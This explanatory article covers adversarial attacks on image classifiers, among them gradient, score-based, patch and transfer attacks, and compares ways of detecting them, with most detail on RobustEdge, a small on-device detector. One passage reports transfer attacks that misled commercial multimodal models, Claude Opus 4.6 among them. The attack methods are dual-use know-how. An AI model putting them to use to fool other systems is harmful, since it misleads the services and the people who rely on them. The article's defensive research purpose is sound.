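# Detecting adversarial images on edge devices before they reach a cloud classifier

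## Edge devices, cloud classifiers and adversarial images

Edge-based adversarial detection is a security measure for image-recognition systems that run on two machines. The edge device, a camera, phone or small computer, captures an image and sends it to a remote server. The server runs the cloud classifier, a large neural network that assigns the image to a class such as "banana" or "stop sign". Engineers split the work this way because a large network needs more memory, computing power and energy than a small battery-powered device can supply. An attacker can alter an image so that the cloud classifier mislabels it, often with changes too small for a person to notice. As a defence, a much smaller model on the device, called the edge detector, checks each image before it leaves and blocks suspect ones.

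### One image, with and without a detector

Suppose a phone photographs a banana. The sensor turns the light into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Software on the phone corrects colour and exposure, shrinks the picture and usually compresses it into a JPEG file, which the phone sends to a server over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. The server unpacks the file, resizes the picture to the dimensions the classifier accepts and typically divides every pixel value by 255, so that all of them lie between 0 and 1. The classifier then computes one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The server sends the class with the largest number back to the phone, in this case as "banana, 97%".

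Nothing in this chain checks whether anyone has tampered with the picture. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) takes this arrangement as its baseline and adds a detector on the device. Just before transmission, the detector computes a score from the image's pixels. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the phone sends the image to the cloud classifier. If it is above, the image stays on the phone and the user gets no answer. The detector takes up about 12 kilobytes and only sorts images into "send" and "block", so the device does not classify what they show.

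### What makes an image adversarial

Write C(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to an image x. An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ for which

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, a set of small changes spread over the whole image, and ε is the budget that limits its size. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly stricter version, in which the new class must differ from the correct one, not just from the classifier's earlier answer. This difference matters when the classifier also makes mistakes on unaltered images. The perturbed image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

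*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ways to measure the size of δ. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. Values of ε can't be compared directly across these measures.

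Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker can shift every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every shift raises the sum. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the sum rises by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the sum rises by about 47. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complex, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

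### The main attacks

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the trick in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct class. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

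Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α. After each step, it clips the image to the permitted range around the original, so the total change never exceeds ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) also started each run from a random point inside that range. Runs from 100,000 random starts on the same image ended at very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

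The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f drops to zero or below once the classifier gives the attacker's class, and the constant c sets how much that goal weighs against keeping δ small. The attack finds a suitable c by repeated trial. Carlini and Wagner tried it on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded on every image.

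All these methods need the gradient, which can be unreliable. If a classifier's raw output values are very large, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and PGD stalls, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Square Attack avoids this problem by using only the scores that the classifier returns. It starts by covering the image with thin vertical stripes of changed colour. Then it repeatedly recolours a square patch of pixels at a random position, sends the result to the classifier, and keeps the change only if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink as the search continues.

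*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a test suite called AutoAttack. The suite contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers on defences. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than the original papers reported. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as a minimum test for any new defence.

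In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the perturbation budget and let the attacker replace a small part of the image with any pattern. They trained the pattern to raise the average probability of one target class across many photographs, pasting it in at random positions, sizes and angles. The finished patch therefore works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photographed banana "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside it.

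A patch is plainly visible, so the formula with ε does not cover it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that fits better: the classifier's answer changes but a human annotator's does not. In the banana example, a person looking at the table still sees a banana.

### What the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks in their basic form, since they compute gradients, which requires access to the network. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit images and see the classifier's outputs. The attack is score-based if these outputs include confidence scores, as in Square Attack, and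 decision-based if they contain only the final label. NIST notes that recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker may not need to query the target at all, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to mislead one network also misleads another. The attacker builds the image with white-box methods on a substitute network and uses it against the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained such substitutes using only the labels that commercial services returned. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84% of the resulting images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%.

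Ten years on, transfer still works against far larger systems. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five openly available models to make perturbed images with ε = 16/255. In August 2026 they tested the images on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that describe pictures in words. On average, 66.7% of the images drew a description matching the attacker's chosen picture instead of the real one, from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini-3.7-Flash. The best earlier method reached 45.2%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, shown a picture of a woman next to a perturbed copy, took the two for different people.

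Papers on edge detectors sometimes use these terms in nonstandard ways. Moitra and colleagues call a test "white-box" when the attack images come from the same network that supplied the detector's training examples, and "black-box" when they come from a different one. Neither label depends on whether the attacker knows that a detector exists. Moitra and colleagues also classify AutoAttack as a score-based attack, although three of its four components use gradients.

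### Where an attacker can alter the image

An attacker can first intervene in the scene itself, by changing something in front of the camera without touching the device. Besides patches, Chattopadhyay and colleagues list stickers, printed pictures, 3D-printed objects, patterned clothing and projected light. Such an attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, so Brown and colleagues trained their patch under random rotations and sizes.

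An attacker can also alter the image file before the device processes it. A user may save a picture that someone else has perturbed and then open it in an app that sends it to the cloud, or malicious software may overwrite a photograph in the phone's storage. Here the attacker controls exact pixel values, as FGSM and PGD assume. Later compression does not reliably remove the effect of the perturbation. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the attack's success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%.

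An attacker who controls a router or relay server between the device and the cloud could also swap or perturb the image in transit, if the connection does not protect it against tampering.

Finally, an attacker can bypass the edge device and send an image straight to the cloud service. Many providers sell access to their models over the internet, and anyone with an account can submit images from an ordinary computer. Papernot and colleagues reached their targets this way, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack that reached Google's Cloud Vision service the same way.

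### Scores, thresholds and detection rates

Researchers use two rates to measure how well a detector separates adversarial images from clean ones. In an invented example, five clean images receive detection scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five adversarial images receive 0.25, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The detector flags every image that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

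| Threshold | Adversarial images flagged | True-positive rate | Clean images flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more clean images. No threshold in this example catches every attack without a false alarm, because the scores of attacks and clean images overlap.

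To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 22 of the 25 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

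The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in practice. Two detectors with an AUC of 0.88 can differ widely in how many attacks they catch when the operator can tolerate blocking only one clean image in a hundred. A working system needs a single threshold, and Moitra and colleagues set theirs using only clean images. They ran 1,000 through the trained detector and set the final threshold at the 92nd percentile of the scores, which about 8 in 100 similar clean images will exceed.

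## Where detection happens and what the detector needs to know

In the banana example, the phone made its decision before it sent anything, and it used only the picture's pixels. Most detectors in the literature work differently, so an exact definition is useful. A standalone edge detector computes a score D(x) from an image x and compares it with a fixed threshold τ, under three conditions:

1. The device computes D(x) before it transmits the image.
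2. The computation uses nothing from the cloud classifier: no weights, internal values or outputs.
3. The result controls transmission. If D(x) > τ, the image stays on the device.

The conditions apply to the running system, not to training. Most detectors learn from adversarial images, and making those requires a network to attack. For RobustEdge, Moitra and colleagues attacked a separately trained network, which the finished detector does not need. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022), also proposed a detector with no access to the internal features of the model it protects.

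The second condition limits what the detector can determine. Whether an image counts as adversarial depends on a particular classifier, because the definition requires C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). A standalone detector cannot compute C, so it can only look for signs that someone has altered the pixels. It may flag a perturbed image that the cloud classifier would have labelled correctly, and it cannot check whether an image it lets through will cause an error. Detectors with access to the classifier have more information to use.

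### Detectors attached to the classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, called activations. Early layers tend to pick out simple features such as edges, and later layers combine them into more abstract ones. An attached detector reads the activations of one of these layers.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary images, then attacked it to make an adversarial copy of every training image. They then froze the classifier's weights, attached a small network to one of its layers, and trained that network to output the probability that an image is adversarial.

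They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that pushed it below 10%. Attaching the detector to a middle layer worked best for FGSM and its repeated version, while a later layer worked best for DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary between classes.

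On larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, the detector's accuracy was at least 85% in all settings but one, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget then detected the weaker version with 78% accuracy. The weaker attack had therefore left detectable traces that the first detector had not learned to recognise during training.

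Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, replaced trial and error with a measurement. For each layer l, they compared the activations for a clean image with those for its adversarial copy:

ANS_l = √((a_adv − a)²).

A large value means the perturbation changes that layer a lot. In VGG19, a common image classifier, the value peaked at layers 4 and 7 for both FGSM and PGD. Sterneck and colleagues attached a small detector after layer 7. If the detector flags an image, the classifier skips its remaining layers, which saves computation.

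This detector reached an AUC of 1.0 on all five PGD attacks when trained on the weakest, but only 0.618 on the weakest when trained on the strongest. Metzen and colleagues also found that a detector trained on small perturbations usually recognises large ones, but that the reverse often fails. The strong attacks are also a poor test of hidden perturbations because they use ε = 8.0, which exceeds the whole range of pixel values if those run from 0 to 1.

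A detector with access to the classifier's activations can still fail to recognise adversarial images made on another network, which is how an outside attacker would often make them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Sterneck and colleagues attached a detector to a ResNet18 classifier. Its AUC was at least 0.999 when the attack images came from that classifier, but between 0 and 0.364 when they came from a separate VGG19 network. An AUC of 0 means that every clean image scored higher than every adversarial one. At the default threshold, the detector flagged nearly all the clean images. The same transfer test on CIFAR-10 gave an AUC of 1.

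Both designs take their input from a layer of the classifier, so they can only run where that layer runs. If the classifier is in the cloud, the device must send the image before detection can start. Skipping the later layers then saves computation in the data centre but doesn't reduce transmission.

An engineer could copy the cloud classifier's early layers onto the device. But in a standard VGG19, the first five convolutional layers alone hold about 555,000 weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 45 times as much space as RobustEdge's 12-kilobyte detector. The operator would also have to update every device whenever the classifier changed.

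A detector that reads the classifier's internal activations stops working when the classifier is replaced, even if both stay in the cloud. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that methods based on these activations apply only to the classifier under study, and runs a statistical test on the input instead. A new classifier may produce a different number of activations at the chosen layer, which the old detector cannot take as input. Even if the numbers match, separately trained networks generally represent the same image differently.

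### Moving an attached detector to a new classifier

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) looked for a way to keep the same detector when the classifier changes. Their detector condenses the classifier's activations at each of four depths into a vector of 128 numbers. It measures how similar the four vectors are to one another and mixes each vector with those it resembles, in two rounds. A small network then turns the mixed vectors and their similarities into a probability that the image is adversarial. This lets the detector learn both what activations look like at each depth and how they relate across depths.

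When a new classifier arrives, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the mixing stage and the final network unchanged. They train new components that condense the new classifier's activations into vectors of the expected size, plus a correction for each depth:

v_corrected = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

Here v_new comes from the new classifier, v_old comes from the old classifier given the same image, and R is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps every output between −1 and 1, so the correction cannot change any entry by more than 0.1.

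The tests covered three changes of classifier on three image collections, using attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877, against 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch. Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave 0.299, which is worse than guessing. That score is low partly because of how the comparison was set up. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 have different layer sizes, so in the change from the first to the second, the unadapted detector received its input through untrained, randomly initialised components and scored 0.141. Direct reuse also failed between two ResNets, which are closely related and have matching layer sizes, with scores of 0.444 in one direction and 0.311 in the other.

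The transfer needs enough data from the new setting. With 1% of the training data, a detector trained from scratch scored 0.789 and GraphRectify scored 0.764. From 5% upwards, GraphRectify had the higher average. It helped most in the change to MobileNetV2, where it scored 0.850 against 0.781. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, though, it sorted only 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% for the detector trained from scratch.

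GraphRectify's correction uses v_old for every incoming image, so the old classifier must keep running beside the new one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a smaller network could learn to imitate the old classifier's vectors, but they have not built one. For a device that sends images to the cloud, GraphRectify solves the replacement problem but not the transmission problem.

### Detection by disagreement

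Other detectors compare the classifier's final outputs and don't use its inner layers. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) is based on the observation that images can take far more values than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide a perturbation. The method makes a simplified copy of the image, runs the classifier on both versions and flags the image if the outputs differ too much.

Two ways to simplify an image are to reduce the number of colour levels and to apply a median filter. With 16 levels instead of 256, the permitted values are 17 steps apart: 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. If an attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 107, both values round to 102 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it from 110 to 118, the values round to 102 and 119, so the change grows from 8 steps to 17. Rounding therefore disturbs the attacker's tuned pattern without removing every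 change.

To measure disagreement, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a clean banana picture probabilities of 0.97 for "banana", 0.02 for "toaster" and 0.01 for everything else, and gives the simplified copy 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. The score is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06. For an adversarial version, simplifying the image might change the probabilities from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which gives a score of 1.40 out of a possible 2. In this invented example, a threshold between the two scores would separate the clean image from the adversarial one.

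*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the method detected adversarial images from the Carlini-Wagner attack with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the detector. A phone could easily make the simplified copy of an image, but the classifier has to process both versions, so with a cloud classifier the original has to leave the phone before the detector can compare the two outputs.

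The extra classifier runs also use a lot of resources. Chen and Ray (2023) report in *GERALT* that such detection needs more than twice the resources of ordinary classification, and they designed software and hardware to reduce this. Three small networks detect adversarial images, and the classifier reuses their intermediate results instead of computing its own early layers. In the chosen configuration, activations from the middle of SqueezeNet, a compact network, feed into the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a larger one.

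On photographs of traffic signs, the combined system classified 94.7% of images correctly, compared with 93.6% for AlexNet alone. Its true-positive rate against DeepFool was 94.8%, but Chen and Ray give no false-positive rate. Their circuit, built on a reprogrammable chip, ran more than three times as fast as standard accelerator designs.

GERALT speeds up a machine that classifies images itself, so the machine doesn't need to send them to a cloud classifier. Its classifier needs the detector's activations, the reverse of the usual dependence, so an engineer can't replace either one without adapting the other.

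A third design compares different models' labels for the same image. *A secure data interaction method based on edge computing* (2024) presents it as the Ensemble-model Adversarial Detection Method (EADM). The device classifies the image with a small network, MobileNetV3-Small, and sends a copy to the cloud, where several larger models also classify it. If the device's label differs from the cloud's combined label, EADM flags the image.

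EADM's voting rule for three cloud models picks the label that at least two of them output, or the first model's label if all three differ. For example, if the cloud models output "cat", "cat" and "dog", the combined label is "cat", and EADM flags the image if the device output any other label. Unlike feature squeezing, the rule needs no threshold.

EADM relies on a pattern in untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label. When an image from such an attack fools two networks, they usually give it different wrong labels. The test used five cloud models, 1,000 clean ImageNet images and 1,000 adversarial images made on MobileNetV3. The attack methods were SIM and Admix, both designed to transfer well to other models. EADM detected more of the adversarial images than feature squeezing and another baseline did, with a lower false-positive rate. It did worse against Admix than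 against SIM, probably because the device and most of the cloud models gave the same wrong label to more of the Admix images.

Retraining the cloud models on adversarial images raised the detection rate further and nearly eliminated false alarms. The retraining images came from MI-FGSM, a version of repeated FGSM, applied to MobileNetV3. Both test attacks build on that method and used the same network, so the test images resembled the retraining images.

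An attacker who aims for one particular wrong label could defeat the vote by making every model output that label. The paper assumes such targeted attacks are hard to transfer between models, but Jia and colleagues' results on commercial models weaken that assumption. EADM also raises a false alarm whenever MobileNetV3 mislabels a clean image that the cloud models label correctly, and the device then marks the user as an attacker.

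EADM protects the answer of the small model on the device by checking it in the cloud. It has to send every image to the cloud, including the adversarial ones, so it fails all three conditions for a standalone edge detector.

### Simplified images on small networks

Feature squeezing and related methods can also be used to try to remove a perturbation. Instead of comparing two answers, the system simplifies every image and keeps only the classifier's answer for the simplified version. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether this works on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks used on edge devices. Both save computation by filtering each channel of an image separately before mixing the channels. The study compared them with ResNet50, a larger network with ordinary convolutions.

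The researchers chose 500 images that all three networks classified correctly and attacked them with FGSM at four strengths. They tried six defences: blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, using fewer colour levels, shrinking and re-enlarging, and blurring followed by JPEG compression. The recovery rate is the share of adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after the defence.

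ResNet50 recovered at most 52.2% of the images, with 16 colour levels. MobileNetV2 reached 26.0% with blurring and JPEG compression, and EfficientNetB0 never exceeded 0.6%. These best results all come from the weakest attack, with ε = 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about an eighth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so an ordinary image file could not store the perturbation accurately. Against the stronger attacks, MobileNetV2 recovered less than 9% of the images.

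The EfficientNetB0 result needs caution. Mukta and colleagues report the same similarity score for this network's images at every attack strength: 4.56 decibels, equivalent to a typical difference of about 59% of the full pixel range. They attribute the score to the network's internal scaling and exclude it from their comparison of image quality, but keep the recovery results. If clean and attacked images reached the network on different scales, it would misclassify almost all the attacked ones, whatever the defence. That could explain why the attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time at all four strengths and almost nothing restored the correct label.

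Mukta and colleagues then propose using the same simplifications to detect attacks. As in feature squeezing, a device would run its classifier on the original and simplified images and reject the image if the outputs differ by more than a threshold. However, in their own results on EfficientNetB0, simplification changed the classifier's answer for many clean images but restored the correct label for almost none of the adversarial ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over the 14 settings in their table. If adversarial outputs change less than clean ones, a rule that flags large changes will mostly block clean images.

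Reversing the rule to flag every image whose label stays the same would not be enough. The strongest median filter changed the label of only 44.8% of clean images, so the reversed rule would have a false-positive rate of 55.2%. A more finely graded score might do better, but the evidence for the asymmetry is incomplete. An adversarial image can move from one wrong label to another without counting as a recovery, so a recovery rate near zero does not show that the labels stayed the same.

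Mukta and colleagues did not measure the proposal's detection rate or false-positive rate, leaving both to future work. They call the overhead negligible because simplifying an image took less than a millisecond. The second run of the classifier takes far longer, since one run of MobileNetV2 took 390 milliseconds on their test computer.

### Reading the device's power use

A detector can also work without the classifier's activations or a second run. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power that a microcontroller, a very small and cheap computer, draws while it classifies an input. An adversarial input produces unusual activations, which affect the power draw because the processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles. A resistor in the supply line turns these variations into a voltage that a converter can record.

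Before deployment, the operator records the power use for about 100 clean inputs of each class and keeps only a narrow frequency band around 26.25 MHz. One recording per class becomes the template. Correlating the other recordings in the class with the template gives a set of similarity values that describes normal operation.

At run time, the microcontroller classifies an input, and AdvScan compares the new recording with the template for the predicted class. A one-sample t-test then gives a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least this large if the input is clean. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵. For a single new recording and 100 reference values, the threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations from the class average. The t-test formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size n, which is 1 here because the sample is the one new recording.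 Setting n to 100, the number of reference values, would flag about 64% of clean inputs.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan with three small models on two microcontrollers against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Over 318,400 inputs, about 42% of them speech recordings and the rest images, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. In a further test, an attacker weakened the perturbation until AdvScan stopped flagging it. In 500 runs per attack, the model's answer was correct again by that point. The attacker did not try to shape the power signal directly.

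Classification and detection together take about 2.6 milliseconds on the microcontroller itself, compared with just under 1 millisecond for classification alone. But the built-in converters take just over 5 million readings a second, and recording a 26.25 MHz signal directly requires more than 52.5 million. The 2.6-millisecond version would therefore need a different filter from the one the paper describes. An external converter is fast enough, but sending its recording to a second chip raises the total to at least 12.6 milliseconds.

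AdvScan detects attacks on a model running on a microcontroller by measuring power use while the model processes an input. It does not need access to the model's weights, but a camera that only forwards pictures has no such model to measure. Adding a small classifier for this purpose would reveal attacks on that classifier, but a perturbation aimed at the cloud classifier might not affect the small one.

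### The designs compared

Of the designs described here, only RobustEdge meets all three conditions, and it targets small perturbations. EdgeShield and PatchBlock also screen images on the device, but for adversarial patches.

| Design | Where detection runs | What it needs for each image | Can it keep an image from reaching the cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached detector | With the classifier, in the cloud | Activations from one of the classifier's layers | No |
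| GraphRectify | With the classifier, in the cloud | Activations from both the new and the old classifier | No |
| Feature squeezing | Wherever the classifier runs | The classifier's outputs for the original and a simplified copy | No, if the classifier is in the cloud |
| GERALT | On the same chip as the classifier | Three small detection networks | Not applicable: classification is local |
| EADM | In the cloud, after the device has classified the image | Labels from the device and from the cloud models | No: the device sends every image |
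| Simplification check on small networks | On the device | Two runs of the device's own classifier | Not applicable: classification is local |
| AdvScan | On the microcontroller or a companion chip | A power recording and the local model's predicted class | Not applicable: classification is local |
| RobustEdge | On the device, before transmission | The image's pixels | Yes |

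## An edge detector for small perturbations

RobustEdge grew out of earlier work at Yale University on chips that run neural networks as analogue circuits, where each output of a layer is an electric current. In *DetectX*, Moitra and Panda (2021) added up the sizes of all the currents leaving a classifier's first layer and found that the perturbation in adversarial images made the total higher than for clean ones. The totals for clean and adversarial images overlapped too much for reliable detection, so Moitra and Panda retrained the first layer to push the totals apart.

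DetectX was attached to the classifier and read its first layer. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* instead used a separate three-layer network as the detector. RobustEdge kept that network, stored its weights in fewer bits and let it stop early on easy images. The extra layers made detection much more accurate. Against PGD with ε = 4/255 on TinyImagenet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, Moitra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 for RobustEdge and 0.56 for DetectX.

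### The energy of a layer

The detector condenses each layer's outputs into one number, which the Yale group calls energy. It has nothing to do with electricity. The energy of layer i is the average size of its outputs, ignoring their signs:

E_i = (1 / chw) · Σ |Z_i|.

Here c is the number of channels, h and w are the height and width of each channel, and the sum runs over all the outputs Z_i. Four outputs of 0.2, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.05 have an energy of 0.1. RobustEdge uses the outputs before ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a strong negative output counts as much as an equally strong positive one.

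A small perturbation can raise this number. Suppose, for example, that three neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 101 and 102, and a filter multiplies them by −1, 2 and −1. The result is −100 + 202 − 102 = 0. An attack that can change each value by at most 8 might turn the pixels into 108, 93 and 110, and the filter then gives −108 + 186 − 110 = −32. The filter cancels out the gradual change in brightness but responds strongly to the jagged pattern the attack adds. Grass, hair and gravel also create jagged patterns, so energy varies among clean images too.

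### Training one layer at a time

Training starts with a supply of adversarial images. Moitra and colleagues made theirs with PGD at ε = 8/255, attacking a separately trained VGG19 for the two CIFAR collections and a ResNet18 for TinyImagenet. They then trained the detector's first layer to minimise

L_i = y · (E_i − λ_n)² + (1 − y) · (E_i − λ_a)²,

where y is 1 for a clean image and 0 for an adversarial one. The clean target λ_n is 0.1 in every layer. The adversarial target λ_a is 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2 in the third. If a clean image has an energy of 0.25 in the first layer, its loss is (0.25 − 0.1)² = 0.0225. An adversarial image with an energy of 0.40 has a loss of (0.40 − 0.9)² = 0.25, so training works harder on that one.

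After 500 passes through the data, Moitra and colleagues froze the first layer and trained the second in the same way, then froze both and trained the third. Freezing preserves the separation from earlier layers, so each new layer can add to it. In the 2022 detector, the gap between clean and adversarial energies grew with every layer, which mattered most for weak attacks that the first layer could not separate from clean images.

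Networks normally store each weight in 32 bits during training. RobustEdge reduces this to 16 or 12 bits (quantisation), one layer at a time. While layer i is being trained, layers 1 to i use the reduced precision and later layers keep 32 bits. Moitra and colleagues found that this gave better detection than quantising all three layers from the start. The whole procedure took less than two hours on a single graphics card.

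### Limits and early exits

Moitra and colleagues used the same 1,000 clean images to set the final threshold and the limits for the earlier layers. The limits depend on three settings, K = 92, L = 30 and U = 5. In each of the first two layers, the lower limit is the 62nd percentile (K − L) of that layer's energies on the clean images, and the upper limit is the 97th (K + U). The detector immediately sends an image below the lower limit to the cloud and blocks one above the upper limit. Anything in between moves on to the next layer. The third layer has only the final threshold, the 92nd percentile.

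The table follows one weakly perturbed image through the detector, with invented energies and limits.

| Layer | Send if energy is below | Block if energy is above | Energy of this image | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.24 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.41 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 | Block |

The detector would have sent a clean image with an energy of 0.09 in the first layer to the cloud immediately, and would have stopped a strong attack with an energy of 0.80 at that layer.

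The rule also affects how many clean images the detector blocks. If new clean images resemble the 1,000 in the sample, the first layer sends 62% of them, blocks 3% and passes on 35%. The total blocked depends on how similarly the three layers rank clean images. If the rankings are identical, the detector blocks 8%, made up of the top 3% in the first layer and the next 5% in the third. If the rankings are unrelated, it would block about 5%.

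### Size and design choices

The three layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. They turn 3 colour channels into 8 channels, then 8 into 16, then 16 into 32. If the filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, the layers hold

3·8·9 + 8·16·9 + 16·32·9 = 216 + 1,152 + 4,608 = 5,976 weights.

This agrees with the count of about 5,900 parameters that *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* reports. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the detector takes up 11,952 bytes, which matches RobustEdge's figure of about 12 kilobytes. At 12 bits it would need about 9 kilobytes. More than three quarters of the weights are in the third layer, so an image that exits early avoids most of the computation.

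Making the detector wider did not help. The 2022 paper compared it with a version that had 64, 128 and 256 channels, which would hold about 62 times as many weights, and found that the small one separated clean and adversarial energies better. When Moitra and colleagues tested two moderately wider networks, the narrowest still had the highest AUC and used the least electricity. A wide network could reproduce a narrow one by duplicating its channels, so the wider versions did not lack capacity and must have trained less well. Using more than three layers brought only marginal gains and used more resources.

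The group also left out batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each channel's outputs to a standard range, because detectors without it separated the energies better. That makes sense because the detector relies on the size of the outputs.

Reducing precision to 12 bits caused little loss in detecting gradient attacks. For PGD with ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.963 at 12 bits and 0.965 at 16. At 8, 6 and 4 bits, the detector missed more attacks. It also made fewer decisions in the early layers, so it had to run more layers, which offset some of the computation saved by lower precision.

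The exit limits involve a similar trade-off. With L = 5, the lower limit rises to the 87th percentile, so most clean images exit after one layer, but so do more of the weakly perturbed ones. Moitra and colleagues found that L = 5, 10 or 20 gave poor AUCs whatever the value of K. The exact training targets mattered less, with only marginal differences between the seven sets tested in the 2022 paper.

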